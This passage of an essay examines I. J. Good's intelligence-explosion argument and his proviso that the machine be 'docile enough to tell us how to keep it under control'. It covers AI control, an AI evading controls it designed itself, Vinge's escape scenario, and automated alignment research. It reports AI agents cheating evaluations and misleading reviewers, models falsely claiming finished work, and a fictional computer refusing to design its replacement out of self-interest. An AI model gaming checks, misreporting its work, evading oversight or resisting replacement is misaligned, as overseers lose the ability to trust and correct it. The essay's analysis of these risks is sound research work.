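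By definition, the machine is a better designer than any person. Good did not say why it could also design a machine better than itself, which is less obvious. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied a reason in *The Singularity* (2010). If the machine is a better designer than people are, it can design something more intelligent than the best machine that people can design. So if people designed the machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and to each one after that.

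This gives a series of ever better machines, but for an explosion the improvements also have to be large enough, and come quickly enough, to add up to something dramatic. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow and cited his 1951 book review, his IBM lecture and his 1962 chapter. None of the three contains a calculation of how fast the machines would improve.

Good's conclusion about the last invention is stronger. He presented it as a result of the explosion, but it follows from his definition alone, because a machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at inventing, even if it never designs a successor.

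### What the machine would cost

B. V. Bowden, who had edited an early British book on computers, said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that building a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could do so could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost, and he took Bowden's remark as a sign that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. Chalmers's later point that reproduction isn't an obviously extendible method strengthens this reply. Reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but better sex wouldn't necessarily produce more intelligent children.

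Good did not derive the doubling from anything, but it fits his view that the early stages are the hard ones. In 1962 he had thought the main problem was to match a small lizard, and he now expected most of the struggle to be over once a machine had the intelligence of an ape. He also mentioned whales, which are an awkward case. By one estimate he cited, they have about three times as many nerve cells as people, so if brain size were nearly enough for intelligence, some of them should be far cleverer than we are. Good responded that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent.

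To estimate what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth, Good borrowed a figure from C. F. Carter, who had estimated that the economist J. M. Keynes was worth £100,000 million or more to the world. Good turned this into a unit and suggested that the machine might be worth a megakeynes, or £10¹⁷. He added that "the sign is uncertain", so the machine might do harm on the same scale.

Good doubted that anyone would provide more than about a millikeynes (£100 million, or $280 million at the exchange rate of the time) before seeing the machine work. In 1962 he had estimated about $500 million. Simulating every nerve cell of a brain at $10 each might cost $100 billion, about a third of a keynes. Until the machine worked, he expected people and computers to do the best intellectual work in close partnership, and he thought their successes by about 1980 would attract large grants.

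Good concluded that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century and that it would lead to an intelligence explosion, but nobody built one. Events that are slightly more likely than not often fail to happen, but his estimate was still far more optimistic than events justified, as was his earlier guess of 1978 as the date.

### From better machines to an explosion

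Much depends on the size of the improvements, as an example with an invented scale shows. In this example, the first ultraintelligent machine has an ability of 1, and each machine designs one successor.

| Gain in each generation | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 2.3 | 7.6 | 58 | no limit |
| 50%, 33%, 25%, 20% and so on | 2.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 | no limit |
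| 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.4 | about 2.4 |

Every machine in the table is better than the one that designed it, so Good's premise that the machine could design better ones is true in all three cases. But only steady gains of 50% look much like an explosion, multiplying ability about 58 times in ten generations. If the gain starts at 50% and halves each time, ability never exceeds about 2.4 times its starting value. With gains of 50%, 33%, 25% and so on, each generation adds half the starting value, so ability has no ceiling but takes 114 generations to multiply 58 times.

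The table also leaves out time. If each generation took five years, the 58-fold rise would take half a century. Chalmers distinguishes the growth of intelligence from a "speed explosion", an argument he credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose each machine designs a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and that each generation takes two years of work from the designer's point of view. The first generation takes two years, the next takes one, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series fits into four years. Physics would stop this before infinity, as Chalmers says, but speed alone could make a modest series of improvements very abrupt.

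There is a separate literature on how growth depends on feeding intelligence back into design. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* opens with Good's paragraph and treats this "cognitive reinvestment" as an open problem.

### Chalmers's version

To show which part of the argument a critic would have to deny, Chalmers rewrote it using three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

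1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100. His main argument for the first premise was that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour.

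Good's ultraintelligent machine falls somewhere between Chalmers's AI+ and AI++, since it must "far surpass" people by an unspecified amount. Good's guess about doubling the cost would support the step from AI to AI+, and his argument for an explosion supports the step to AI++. Chalmers's conclusion about timing is much weaker than Good's and therefore easier to defend.

Chalmers also qualifies every premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Good had already considered one, a machine that refuses to design its replacement. A shortage of resources is harder to classify, because it might keep the machines from using their capacity or it might mean that they never had it. Chalmers noted this ambiguity and thought it would not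 matter much for his purposes. It matters a good deal if a shortage of computing power stops the machines from improving, because his argument would then hold by treating the main obstacle as an exception.

The reasoning for the last premise also assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers considered this assumption the most promising place to attack. In a reply also titled *The Singularity*, he answered 26 contributions to a symposium on his article and was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on this assumption.

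### Thorstad's objections and some replies

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) was willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he denied that there is good reason to expect their intelligence then to grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude.

Even exponential growth may be too slow for an intelligence explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Many writers therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad argued that such an extraordinary claim needs equally strong evidence, and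 that extrapolating from recent growth is not enough. World population also grew very fast for much of the twentieth century, and in a famous 1960 model, it became infinite by 2026. The United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad's next objection was that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. He also cites computer chips. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chip capacity kept doubling only because companies put in vastly more labour and capital. According to *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum account of his paper, even a slow decline in research productivity becomes substantial over many cycles of self-improvement, and a single bottleneck can halt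 an explosion.

These are good reasons to doubt that an explosion is "unquestionable", but they do not rule one out. Suppose that the first gain is 50% and that each later gain is 5% smaller than the one before it. The gain falls below 4% by the fifty-first generation, and ability eventually levels off, but at more than 7,000 times its starting level. An explosion can therefore stop at 2.4 times the starting ability or continue through almost four orders of magnitude, depending on how steeply returns decline.

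Better computer chips do little to increase the number or ability of human researchers, so companies had to find the extra research effort elsewhere. If AI systems did the research, each improvement would increase the research effort. Even if ideas became harder to find, the machines' ability to find them could grow faster.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an explosion. Thorstad doubts that growth would be sustained through several orders of magnitude, whereas Good claimed only that human intelligence would fall far behind. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a draft paper that defends the singularity hypothesis against recent philosophical criticism, describes a more modest change, a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. Evidence for such a period would not be enough to establish the growth that Thorstad doubts.

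### Measuring the feedback in 2026

Whether machines' research ability grows faster than the difficulty of research is partly an empirical question, and economists have begun to quantify it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quoted Good's claim and replied that an explosion may not follow if returns diminish or the feedback runs into a bottleneck. They sought the conditions for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and computing power. They reserved "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time, a much stronger meaning than Good's.

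Their main quantity is algorithmic efficiency, A. If researchers find a way to reach the same level of capability with half the computing power, A doubles. Efficiency affects the rate of further improvement, Ȧ, in two ways. Earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder, and greater efficiency also produces more capable AI, C, which helps with the research. The condition for acceleration is

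ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1,

where ε(Y, X) is an elasticity, the percentage change in Y that follows from a 1% rise in X. If the total is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially, like the steady 50% gains in the table above. If it is less than 1, growth slows down. An ability that rises by half a point each generation has a total of 0, because the size of the next step does not depend on how far the machines have already come.

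To estimate where AI stands, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many AI tests on a single scale. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency had grown in step with research effort, with both tripling each year. On their figures, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the process to sustain itself, those seven points would have to roughly triple research effort, an increase of about 15% for each point.

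They then compared this with experience at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive, a gain of about 9% a point, compounded over the 16 points. At 15% a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

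The authors concluded that AI was probably not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration. The survey figure seems to support this, because the engineers were judging their own productivity and probably overestimated the gain. An earlier study by Joel Becker and others found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. Faster engineering also does not speed up research by the same amount, because research also needs computing power for experiments.

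But the threshold depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues also listed a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If it does, and research effort still only triples, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 7%, below the 9% they observed. However, they suspected that research effort had recently been growing faster than their figure, which would raise the threshold. Because these inputs are so uncertain, the comparison of 9% with 15% is weak evidence that the feedback falls short.

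The evidence that it is getting stronger is more consistent. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. The models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Both companies were describing their own products, and OpenAI's figure measures how much it uses AI for research, which may not match how much the research benefits.

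Even a real acceleration might be brief. Cunningham and colleagues imagined a system whose computing is split between two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each process uses half the computing at the start, reducing one to zero only halves the total. Overall efficiency can therefore at most double, which is less than the 2.4-fold ceiling in the table. Computing power could also limit the acceleration if better algorithms only help on larger machines, or if every new idea needs an experiment that uses a lot of computing.

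The authors thought "narrow" capabilities were more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. AI could become extremely good at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making algorithms more efficient, without improving as fast at other work. Good's definition does not allow for this, because his machine surpasses people at everything before it starts designing successors. A narrow system could start the feedback well before anyone had built an ultraintelligent machine, and the feedback might never produce one.

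Forecasts vary widely, partly because they concern different events. In an August 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues cited, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines hardware and algorithms, would speed up threefold by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. Clark could be right without a threefold speed-up if the successor was only slightly better or took just as long to build.

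## The condition that the machine be docile

Good claimed that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He applied this condition only to the claim about the last invention, since he thought an intelligence explosion would follow whether or not the machine was docile. If people could not control the machine, they would need at least one more invention, a way to control it, and might get no chance to make it.

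The word "docile" in Good's proviso comes from a Latin word for "easily taught" and now usually means submissive. Either sense fits, since Good expected people to educate the machine like a child. "Enough" makes docility a matter of degree, and the machine needs only enough to answer one question truthfully. "Tell us" makes the machine the source of the method, so Good did not assume that people would already have one. "Keep" suggests that the machine is already under control when it gives its advice, so it has to be docile before anyone knows the method meant to control it.

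### Mild obedience or a circle

On a favourable reading, this is not a serious problem. Training might make the first machine mildly obedient, at least for a while, and people could use that time to ask it for a lasting method of control. Similarly, a householder who knows nothing about locks can pay a locksmith to fit one that will keep out other locksmiths, and has to trust the locksmith only for an afternoon.

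On a less favourable reading, Good's proviso is circular. A machine that advises people on how to control it may leave itself a way around those controls. People can't rely on its advice unless they know that it is honest, and they can't be sure of that without the control that the advice was meant to provide.

Good's sentence becomes circular when people treat it as a plan, because they then have to decide whether to act on the machine's advice about how to control it. To escape the circle, they need a way to check the advice that doesn't depend on trusting the machine. The sentence is not circular as a prediction, because if the machine is in fact docile and competent, its method will work whether or not anyone can prove it.

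Good's weight of evidence measures how well a check distinguishes an honest machine from a dishonest one. In an invented example, reviewers approve 90 per cent of an honest machine's methods and 80 per cent of those from a dishonest machine, which is good at making bad methods look right. Approval then favours honesty by a ratio of only 1.125, or about half a deciban. If the reviewers approved just 1 per cent of the dishonest machine's methods, the ratio would be 90 and the weight almost 20 decibans. The machine's own assurance that its method is safe has no weight if honest and dishonest machines would both give it.

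### Sound advice, and advice that only looks sound

Suppose that engineers want to stop a machine from copying itself onto other computers. The machine designs a gate for its outgoing messages and supplies a proof that the gate can never let out more than a thousand characters a day, far too few to carry a copy. The engineers could not have found the design, but they can follow the proof step by step and build the gate themselves. A false proof would fail their check, so they don't have to trust the machine, and mild obedience is enough in this case. But the proof covers only the gate, and can't establish that the machine won't use its thousand characters to persuade someone to remove the gate.

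An honest machine can also give advice that looks sound but is wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that writes ten research papers, each with evidence that the system's successor is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). All ten depend on the same unproven assumption about how such systems work.

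In a hypothetical case, the engineers start with even odds that the successor is safe, and each of the ten papers on its own would double those odds. If the papers are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1, and the risk of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. If the shared assumption makes the ten papers worth no more than one, the odds are only 2 to 1 and the risk is 33 per cent. A reviewer who checked the papers one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them, and the engineers would then switch on the successor with far too much confidence.

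Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, call a task "crisp" if it has clear criteria for success, as checking a proof does. They call weighing ten related papers a "fuzzy" task, and expect people to misjudge it systematically. Scientists have often made such mistakes and recovered. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an ether that carried light, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon it. But if people wrongly decide that a powerful machine is safe and release it, they may not be able to correct the mistake.

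### What Good wrote about control

Good had approached the problem differently before. In his IBM lecture, he wanted people to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, so the engineers would have had to solve the problem when they designed the machine. In the 1962 chapter, he wanted the United Nations to control a single oracle, but he didn't explain how people could control something cleverer than themselves. In 1965, for the first time, he expected the machine to supply the method. The three ideas are compatible, since a machine that aimed to serve people would presumably tell the United Nations how to control it, but they all depend on someone first making a machine with that aim.

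The rest of the 1965 paper does not explain how to make the machine docile. The closest Good came was his account of the machine's education, which would rely partly on positive and negative reinforcement. He compared this education to a child's and mentioned the attention parents give a baby when it pronounces a new sound. This training was meant to teach the machine language and concepts, and he did not claim it would also make the machine obedient.

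The central control system for the artificial cortex would only keep the machine's thinking orderly, whatever the subject. Good did not try to confine the machine. He suggested giving it artificial limbs, and he expected it to have a multimillion-dollar computer "under its direct control". His only worry about "egotistical" machines was that they might refuse to design a successor. He also declined to guess what principles ultraintelligent machines would use to design later ones, which leaves open whether the successors would inherit the first machine's docility.

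### Quotations that leave out the condition

Many people may know Good's claim without its condition. The documentary film-maker James Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*, that writers who quote the famous paragraph almost always leave out the condition and the paper's opening sentence about human survival. He takes the condition to mean that people won't know how to control the machine and that it will have to tell them.

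History of Information's reference page *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* fits his complaint. It ends the quotation after "ever make" with a full stop and no ellipsis, which makes a conditional claim look unconditional. By contrast, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay that helped to popularise that term, quotes the proviso in full. Two examples are too few to test "almost always", but they do show that the omission happens.

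Good is partly responsible for quotations that omit the condition. In the conclusions of the 1965 paper, he repeated that the machine would be the last invention people need make but left out the condition, so anyone who quotes only the conclusions will omit it without having cut anything. Vinge also added the sentence from the conclusions to his quotation.

Barrat also infers that Good was "acutely aware" that the machines could prove disastrous. Good was certainly aware of the danger, since he had named human extermination as a possible outcome in the IBM lecture, but "acutely" is harder to justify from half a sentence in a paper of more than fifty pages.

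### Vinge's objection

In an essay presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote that Good had understood the runaway growth of intelligence but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". Vinge objected that such a machine would not be humankind's "tool", any more than people are the tools of "rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees".

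Vinge also argued that people could not keep the machine confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the masters' time, and within a few such years the prisoner would surely find a way out. Vinge thought that building rules into the machine's mind would not help much either, because any rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than unrestricted machines, and competition would favour the more dangerous kind.

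One reply to the comparison with rabbits is that intelligence and obedience can vary independently, an instance of what philosophers call the orthogonality thesis. Evolution gave people aims other than serving rabbits, and rabbits had no part in choosing those aims. Engineers would have some influence over the aims of a machine they built. Vinge similarly wrote that a creature "built de novo" might be much more benign than one "based on fang and talon".

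The reply shows at most that an obedient ultraintelligent machine is possible. If intelligence and obedience are independent, making a machine more intelligent will not make it more obedient, so someone still has to find out how to do that. The reply also doesn't answer Vinge's point about competition, because obedient machines could be possible and still lose out to less restricted ones. Good's proviso doesn't require permanent obedience, however. The machine would have to cooperate only until it had told people how to control it and they had put its method into effect. If it thought a million times faster than they did, even that might be a long time to rely on its cooperation.

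### AI systems as alignment researchers

Asking the machine for help is now a leading proposal for controlling very capable AI. AI agents could do more and more alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Bowkis and colleagues describe a version in which researchers first build agents that can run alignment experiments, then confirm that these agents are not scheming. The agents help gather evidence about whether the next generation is safe, that generation does the same for its successor, and people hand over most of the research once the agents are better than people at all of it.

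This resembles the favourable reading of Good's proviso, except that each system advises on a successor that is, ideally, only slightly more capable, so no system has to explain how to control itself. The first system must still be trustworthy for some other reason, and errors can accumulate along the chain. If each generation had an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous successor, the chance of at least one such mistake in twenty generations would be about 18 per cent.

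AI companies have begun to try parts of the plan. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether the company's language models could "help align themselves". In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, a problem close to the one people would face in supervising an ultraintelligent machine. The paper reports that the agents did better than human researchers.

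Bowkis and colleagues warn that even agents that are not scheming would make errors that are harder to catch than human ones. Training an agent on human approval tends to remove only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that reviewers might not think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but that may change as the work gets harder to check.

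### An experiment with ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a test of a limited form of the plan. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, freely available language models, one kind at a time. These included deception, power seeking, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests.

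For each failure, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. Each agent chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one processor. The rules forbade it to use test data or to copy the behaviour of a stronger model. A separate evaluator then scored the trained model on three to five public tests, using for each the formula

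closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline),

where the baseline is the original model's score. A result of 1 means perfect behaviour and 0 means no improvement. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these figures, which drops to zero if a method fails to improve even one of them. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

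For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on an extra test that the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced the bad behaviour in almost all conditions tried with Petri, an auditing program that holds conversations designed to provoke it.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 people, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy scores. In another test, 30 runs that began with a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their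 own direction. The second test is better evidence that the agents could manage without expert guidance on these problems.

Another trial came closer to Good's situation. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried more than 50 solutions, and the best used only about 2,400 training examples. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on the Petri audit, while the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. But the gap in ability was only two points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment.

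Anthropic's copy of the study has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. "Well-characterized" describes the findings better. The tests and audits only approximate how a model will behave in use, and the researchers did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. The methods may also have harmed abilities that nobody measured.

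### Why known failures do not settle the circularity

The agents succeeded on problems that people already knew how to check. Researchers had identified the failures and chosen tests for them, and the evaluator's scores showed which methods worked, so nobody had to take an agent's word, as with the gate and its proof. Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because they were easier to check than most alignment research. Good's proviso that the machine be docile is harder to rely on when the machine recommends a remedy for a danger that people have not recognised and cannot test for. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents would have no score to improve if a failure were new or too rare to have a test.

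The study also gives only limited evidence that the agents were docile. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. In ten it made training data that imitated the tests, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the 39 produced a method that the authors reported as a success.

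However, the 2.4 per cent figure counts only the cheating that the monitors caught. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which also approved their code and confirmed the suspected cases, so the agents and their monitors probably share any blind spot it has. According to the paper, the agents were also not trying hard to avoid detection, whereas a more determined system might.

Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise that would test the checking more directly. One team would have an agent hide errors in research, and another team, also using agents, would try to find them. This would give an estimate of how often bad advice gets past reviewers, the figure that made the difference between half a deciban and almost 20 in the example above. The estimate would apply only to agents about as good at hiding errors as those in the exercise, and an ultraintelligent machine would be much better at it.

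## What the paper took from science fiction

Right after the sentence about docility, Good remarked that it was "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction", and that people should sometimes take science fiction seriously. A few paragraphs later, after suggesting that the machines might make the human race redundant, he admitted that his remarks could look fanciful, but said they seemed to him urgent and "worthy of emphasis outside of science fiction". By May 1964, then, he knew of stories that made his point, but he did not say he had learned it from them.

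### Which point Good meant

"This point" could mean the explosion, the last invention or the need for control. The previous sentence is about the last invention and its condition, so grammatically it should be one of those. But the rest of the passage suggests that Good meant the explosion. The one story he went on to describe is about a machine that refuses to design a better one. He then cited Bowden's television remark as proof that highly intelligent people can overlook the "intelligence explosion", which seems to be an example of the silence he had just complained about.

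The worry about control is the least likely reading, because people often raised it outside fiction. Turing had raised it on the BBC, and newspapers had done so before him. Ascher (1962) reported in *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* that an August 1961 editorial in the *Ithaca Journal*, a local paper in New York State, reassured uneasy readers that "one can always pull out the plug". Good probably meant the explosion together with its result, that people would have nothing left to invent. He joined the two with a "thus" and seems to have thought of them as one idea.

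If so, Good was roughly right that people seldom made the point. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) names four mathematicians who took up such ideas after computers arrived: Stanislaw Ulam in 1958, Good, Solomonoff in 1985 and Vinge in 1993. Only Ulam wrote before Good's 1965 paper, and his remark was about the accelerating progress of technology in general.

### The machine that kept its job

Good credited at least one idea in the 1965 paper to a story. In his 1962 chapter, he had suggested, without giving a source, that a selfish machine might refuse to design its replacement. In 1965 he attributed this problem to "one science fiction story", in which the machine refused because it did not want to be put out of a job, but he named neither the story nor its author. Both times, his remedy was that the machine could improve itself instead.

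The story was very probably "The Day of Reckoning" by Jackson W. Granholm, published in July 1956 in *Computers and Automation*, an American monthly for people who worked with computers. In the story, a group of scientists has just finished SUPERVAC, the largest and fastest digital calculator in the world. One of them, Dr. Reebe, proposes that they stop designing calculators and leave the job to SUPERVAC, which would start with its own successor and, he hopes, go on to design the best calculator possible. His team writes the requirements as equations, and graduate students turn these into code. The scientists then ask SUPERVAC for the detailed design of its "superior successor".

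SUPERVAC calculates for twelve and a half hours, stopping more and more often to recheck its data. It then prints that it reckons it has an "excellent position" and does not wish to relinquish it at this time, before shutting itself down. Ptak (2011), a bookseller, compares this answer to that of Herman Melville's clerk Bartleby, who "would prefer not to".

The request, the refusal and the reason all match Good's summary, and "excellent position" sounds like an employee describing a job. Good also knew the magazine, which published his article "Could a Machine Make Probability Judgments?" in 1959. He cited that article in both the 1962 chapter and the 1965 paper. Another writer could have told the same joke, and Good could have heard the plot from a colleague without reading the story, but Granholm's story fits so closely that proposing another source would require evidence.

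It is harder to say when Good came across the story. He may have had it in mind in 1962 and left it out, or he may have thought of the selfish machine himself and found the story afterwards. The chapter's notes credit other people's ideas quite carefully, including a point Fairthorne had made to him privately, which slightly favours the second explanation. But the story had already been in print for six years.

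Good treated the machine's refusal as an obstacle to the explosion. He suggested that a machine could instead improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. SUPERVAC might well have agreed to this, since it would never have had to give up its position. But SUPERVAC had just disobeyed its operators out of self-interest, so it was not docile, and Good's remedy would have given it more equipment. Good did not point this out, although he told the story in the paragraph after the docility proviso.

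Besides the objection that Good took from it, the story contains an assumption that he also made. Granholm's scientists assume that a good enough computer could design a better one. Granholm published the story two and a half years before the IBM lecture, the earliest text in which Good is known to have made the same assumption. Granholm did not describe an explosion, however. Reebe wants one successor and then the "optimum calculator", after which there would be nothing left to improve.

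### The reference list

For the explosion itself, Good cited his 1951 review of Hartree's book, his IBM lecture and his 1962 chapter (references 22, 34 and 44). The full reference list has 112 entries, 29 of them by Good, and contains no fiction. "The Human Preserve" is an article Good wrote for the magazine *Spaceflight*, and "The Compleat Robot" is an essay by the philosopher Michael Scriven, though both titles sound as if they might be stories.

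The lack of fiction in the paper's references is only weak evidence that fiction did not influence Good. Scientists rarely cite stories, and Good left out the one story that he certainly used. To use invented figures, if a scientist who had taken an idea from fiction would leave fiction out of the references nine times in ten, and one who hadn't would always leave it out, the likelihood ratio would be 0.9, or about half a deciban of evidence against borrowing.

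Elsewhere in the paper, Good predicted that people and computers would do the best intellectual work together, in a relationship that others called "symbiotic", and gave the example of a chess player who works closely with a program. He traced the idea to Newman, who had told him in 1946 that a mathematician might use an electronic computer as "rough paper". A similar partnership appears in Fritz Leiber's "The 64-Square Madhouse", published in the magazine *If* in May 1962, in which a programmer adjusts a chess computer between games to exploit the next opponent's weaknesses. According to Ascher, the story points to the value of the programmer and computer as a "symbiotic partnership". If Good had not named his source, this resemblance could be mistaken for evidence that he got the idea from Leiber.

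### Machines that make machines

Stories about machines that make machines are older than computers. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) begins with Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844), whose narrator finds the sight of "machines making machines" in industrial Manchester mysterious and even awful. In 1863, four years after *The Origin of Species* appeared, Samuel Butler applied Darwin's theory to machinery in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper. He suggested that people were creating their own successors and would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought the machines would probably treat people kindly for as long as they relied on people to feed, repair and reproduce them.

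Butler developed this in *Erewhon* (1872), arguing that machines already produced nearly all other machines and that improvements seemed able to accumulate without limit from one generation to the next. But in *Erewhon* people make the improvements, because they expect to profit from them, and the machines benefit without designing anything.

Butler's *Erewhon* is the one work of fiction with a documented connection to Good's circle, because Turing referred to it in a 1951 lecture when he predicted that machines would take control. Good could therefore have absorbed some of Butler's ideas from Turing without reading the book. Turing took the idea of a machine takeover from Butler, but *Erewhon* doesn't include a machine that designs a better machine. Good must have found that idea somewhere else or thought of it himself.

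It does appear in later fiction. The table compares Butler's novel with nine later works, all from before the 1965 paper.

| Work | Do machines design better machines? | Does the process accelerate? | Does control fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, *Erewhon* (1872) | No, people improve them | Machines develop faster than living things | People fear it will and destroy the machines |
| S. Fowler Wright, "Automata" (1929) | Yes | Yes | Yes, and people die out |
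| John W. Campbell, "The Last Evolution" (1932) | Yes, over several rounds | Yes | No, aliens wipe people out |
| Campbell, "The Machine" (1935) | Yes, on its makers' orders | Speed matters little to the plot | No revolt, but the machine decides to leave |
| Jack Williamson, "With Folded Hands" (1947) | No, they make more of the same | No | Yes, nobody can change their orders |
| Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | Yes, with human mathematicians | No | Partly, the machines quietly steer people |
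| Philip K. Dick, "Second Variety" (1953) | Yes | New kinds keep appearing | Yes |
| Granholm, "The Day of Reckoning" (1956) | It refuses to | No | Yes, as a joke |
| Asimov, "The Last Question" (1956) | Yes | No, a generation can last a million years | No |
| BBC, *A for Andromeda* (1961) | No, it designs living things | No | Yes, until a scientist destroys it |

"The Last Evolution" comes closest to Good's explosion. When a species from another solar system invades the Earth, the machines design a superintelligent machine to fight it. That machine starts further rounds of design, each producing a more sophisticated machine. The last two people console themselves that the machines evolve in "overnight leaps" instead of needing thousands of years for each step. The final machine drives the invaders off, but by then it is the only surviving species on Earth. Campbell published the story 26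 years before the IBM lecture. He was also an influential editor, so other writers probably knew the idea.

In Wright's "Automata", published in *Weird Tales*, the machines learn to do without human servicing and then begin to design their own offspring. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a book chapter that gives a fuller account of these plots, adds that only a war disastrous enough to destroy the world's machinery could have prevented their takeover. The story therefore combines machines that design better machines, an accelerating process and a loss of control. The robots in Dick's "Second Variety" begin as weapons. They become so dangerous that their designers can't go near them and have to let them reproduce by themselves. The robots then start to produce new kinds of killer that look increasingly human.

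In Asimov's two stories, machines help design better machines without any explosion. In "The Evitable Conflict", mathematicians use one artificial brain to help them work out a more complicated one, and after ten such steps they have the Machines that manage the world's economy. This is close to Good's 1962 plan for the baby Newton. In "The Last Question", computers design and build their own successors, and one may spend a million years or more gathering the data it needs to build the next.

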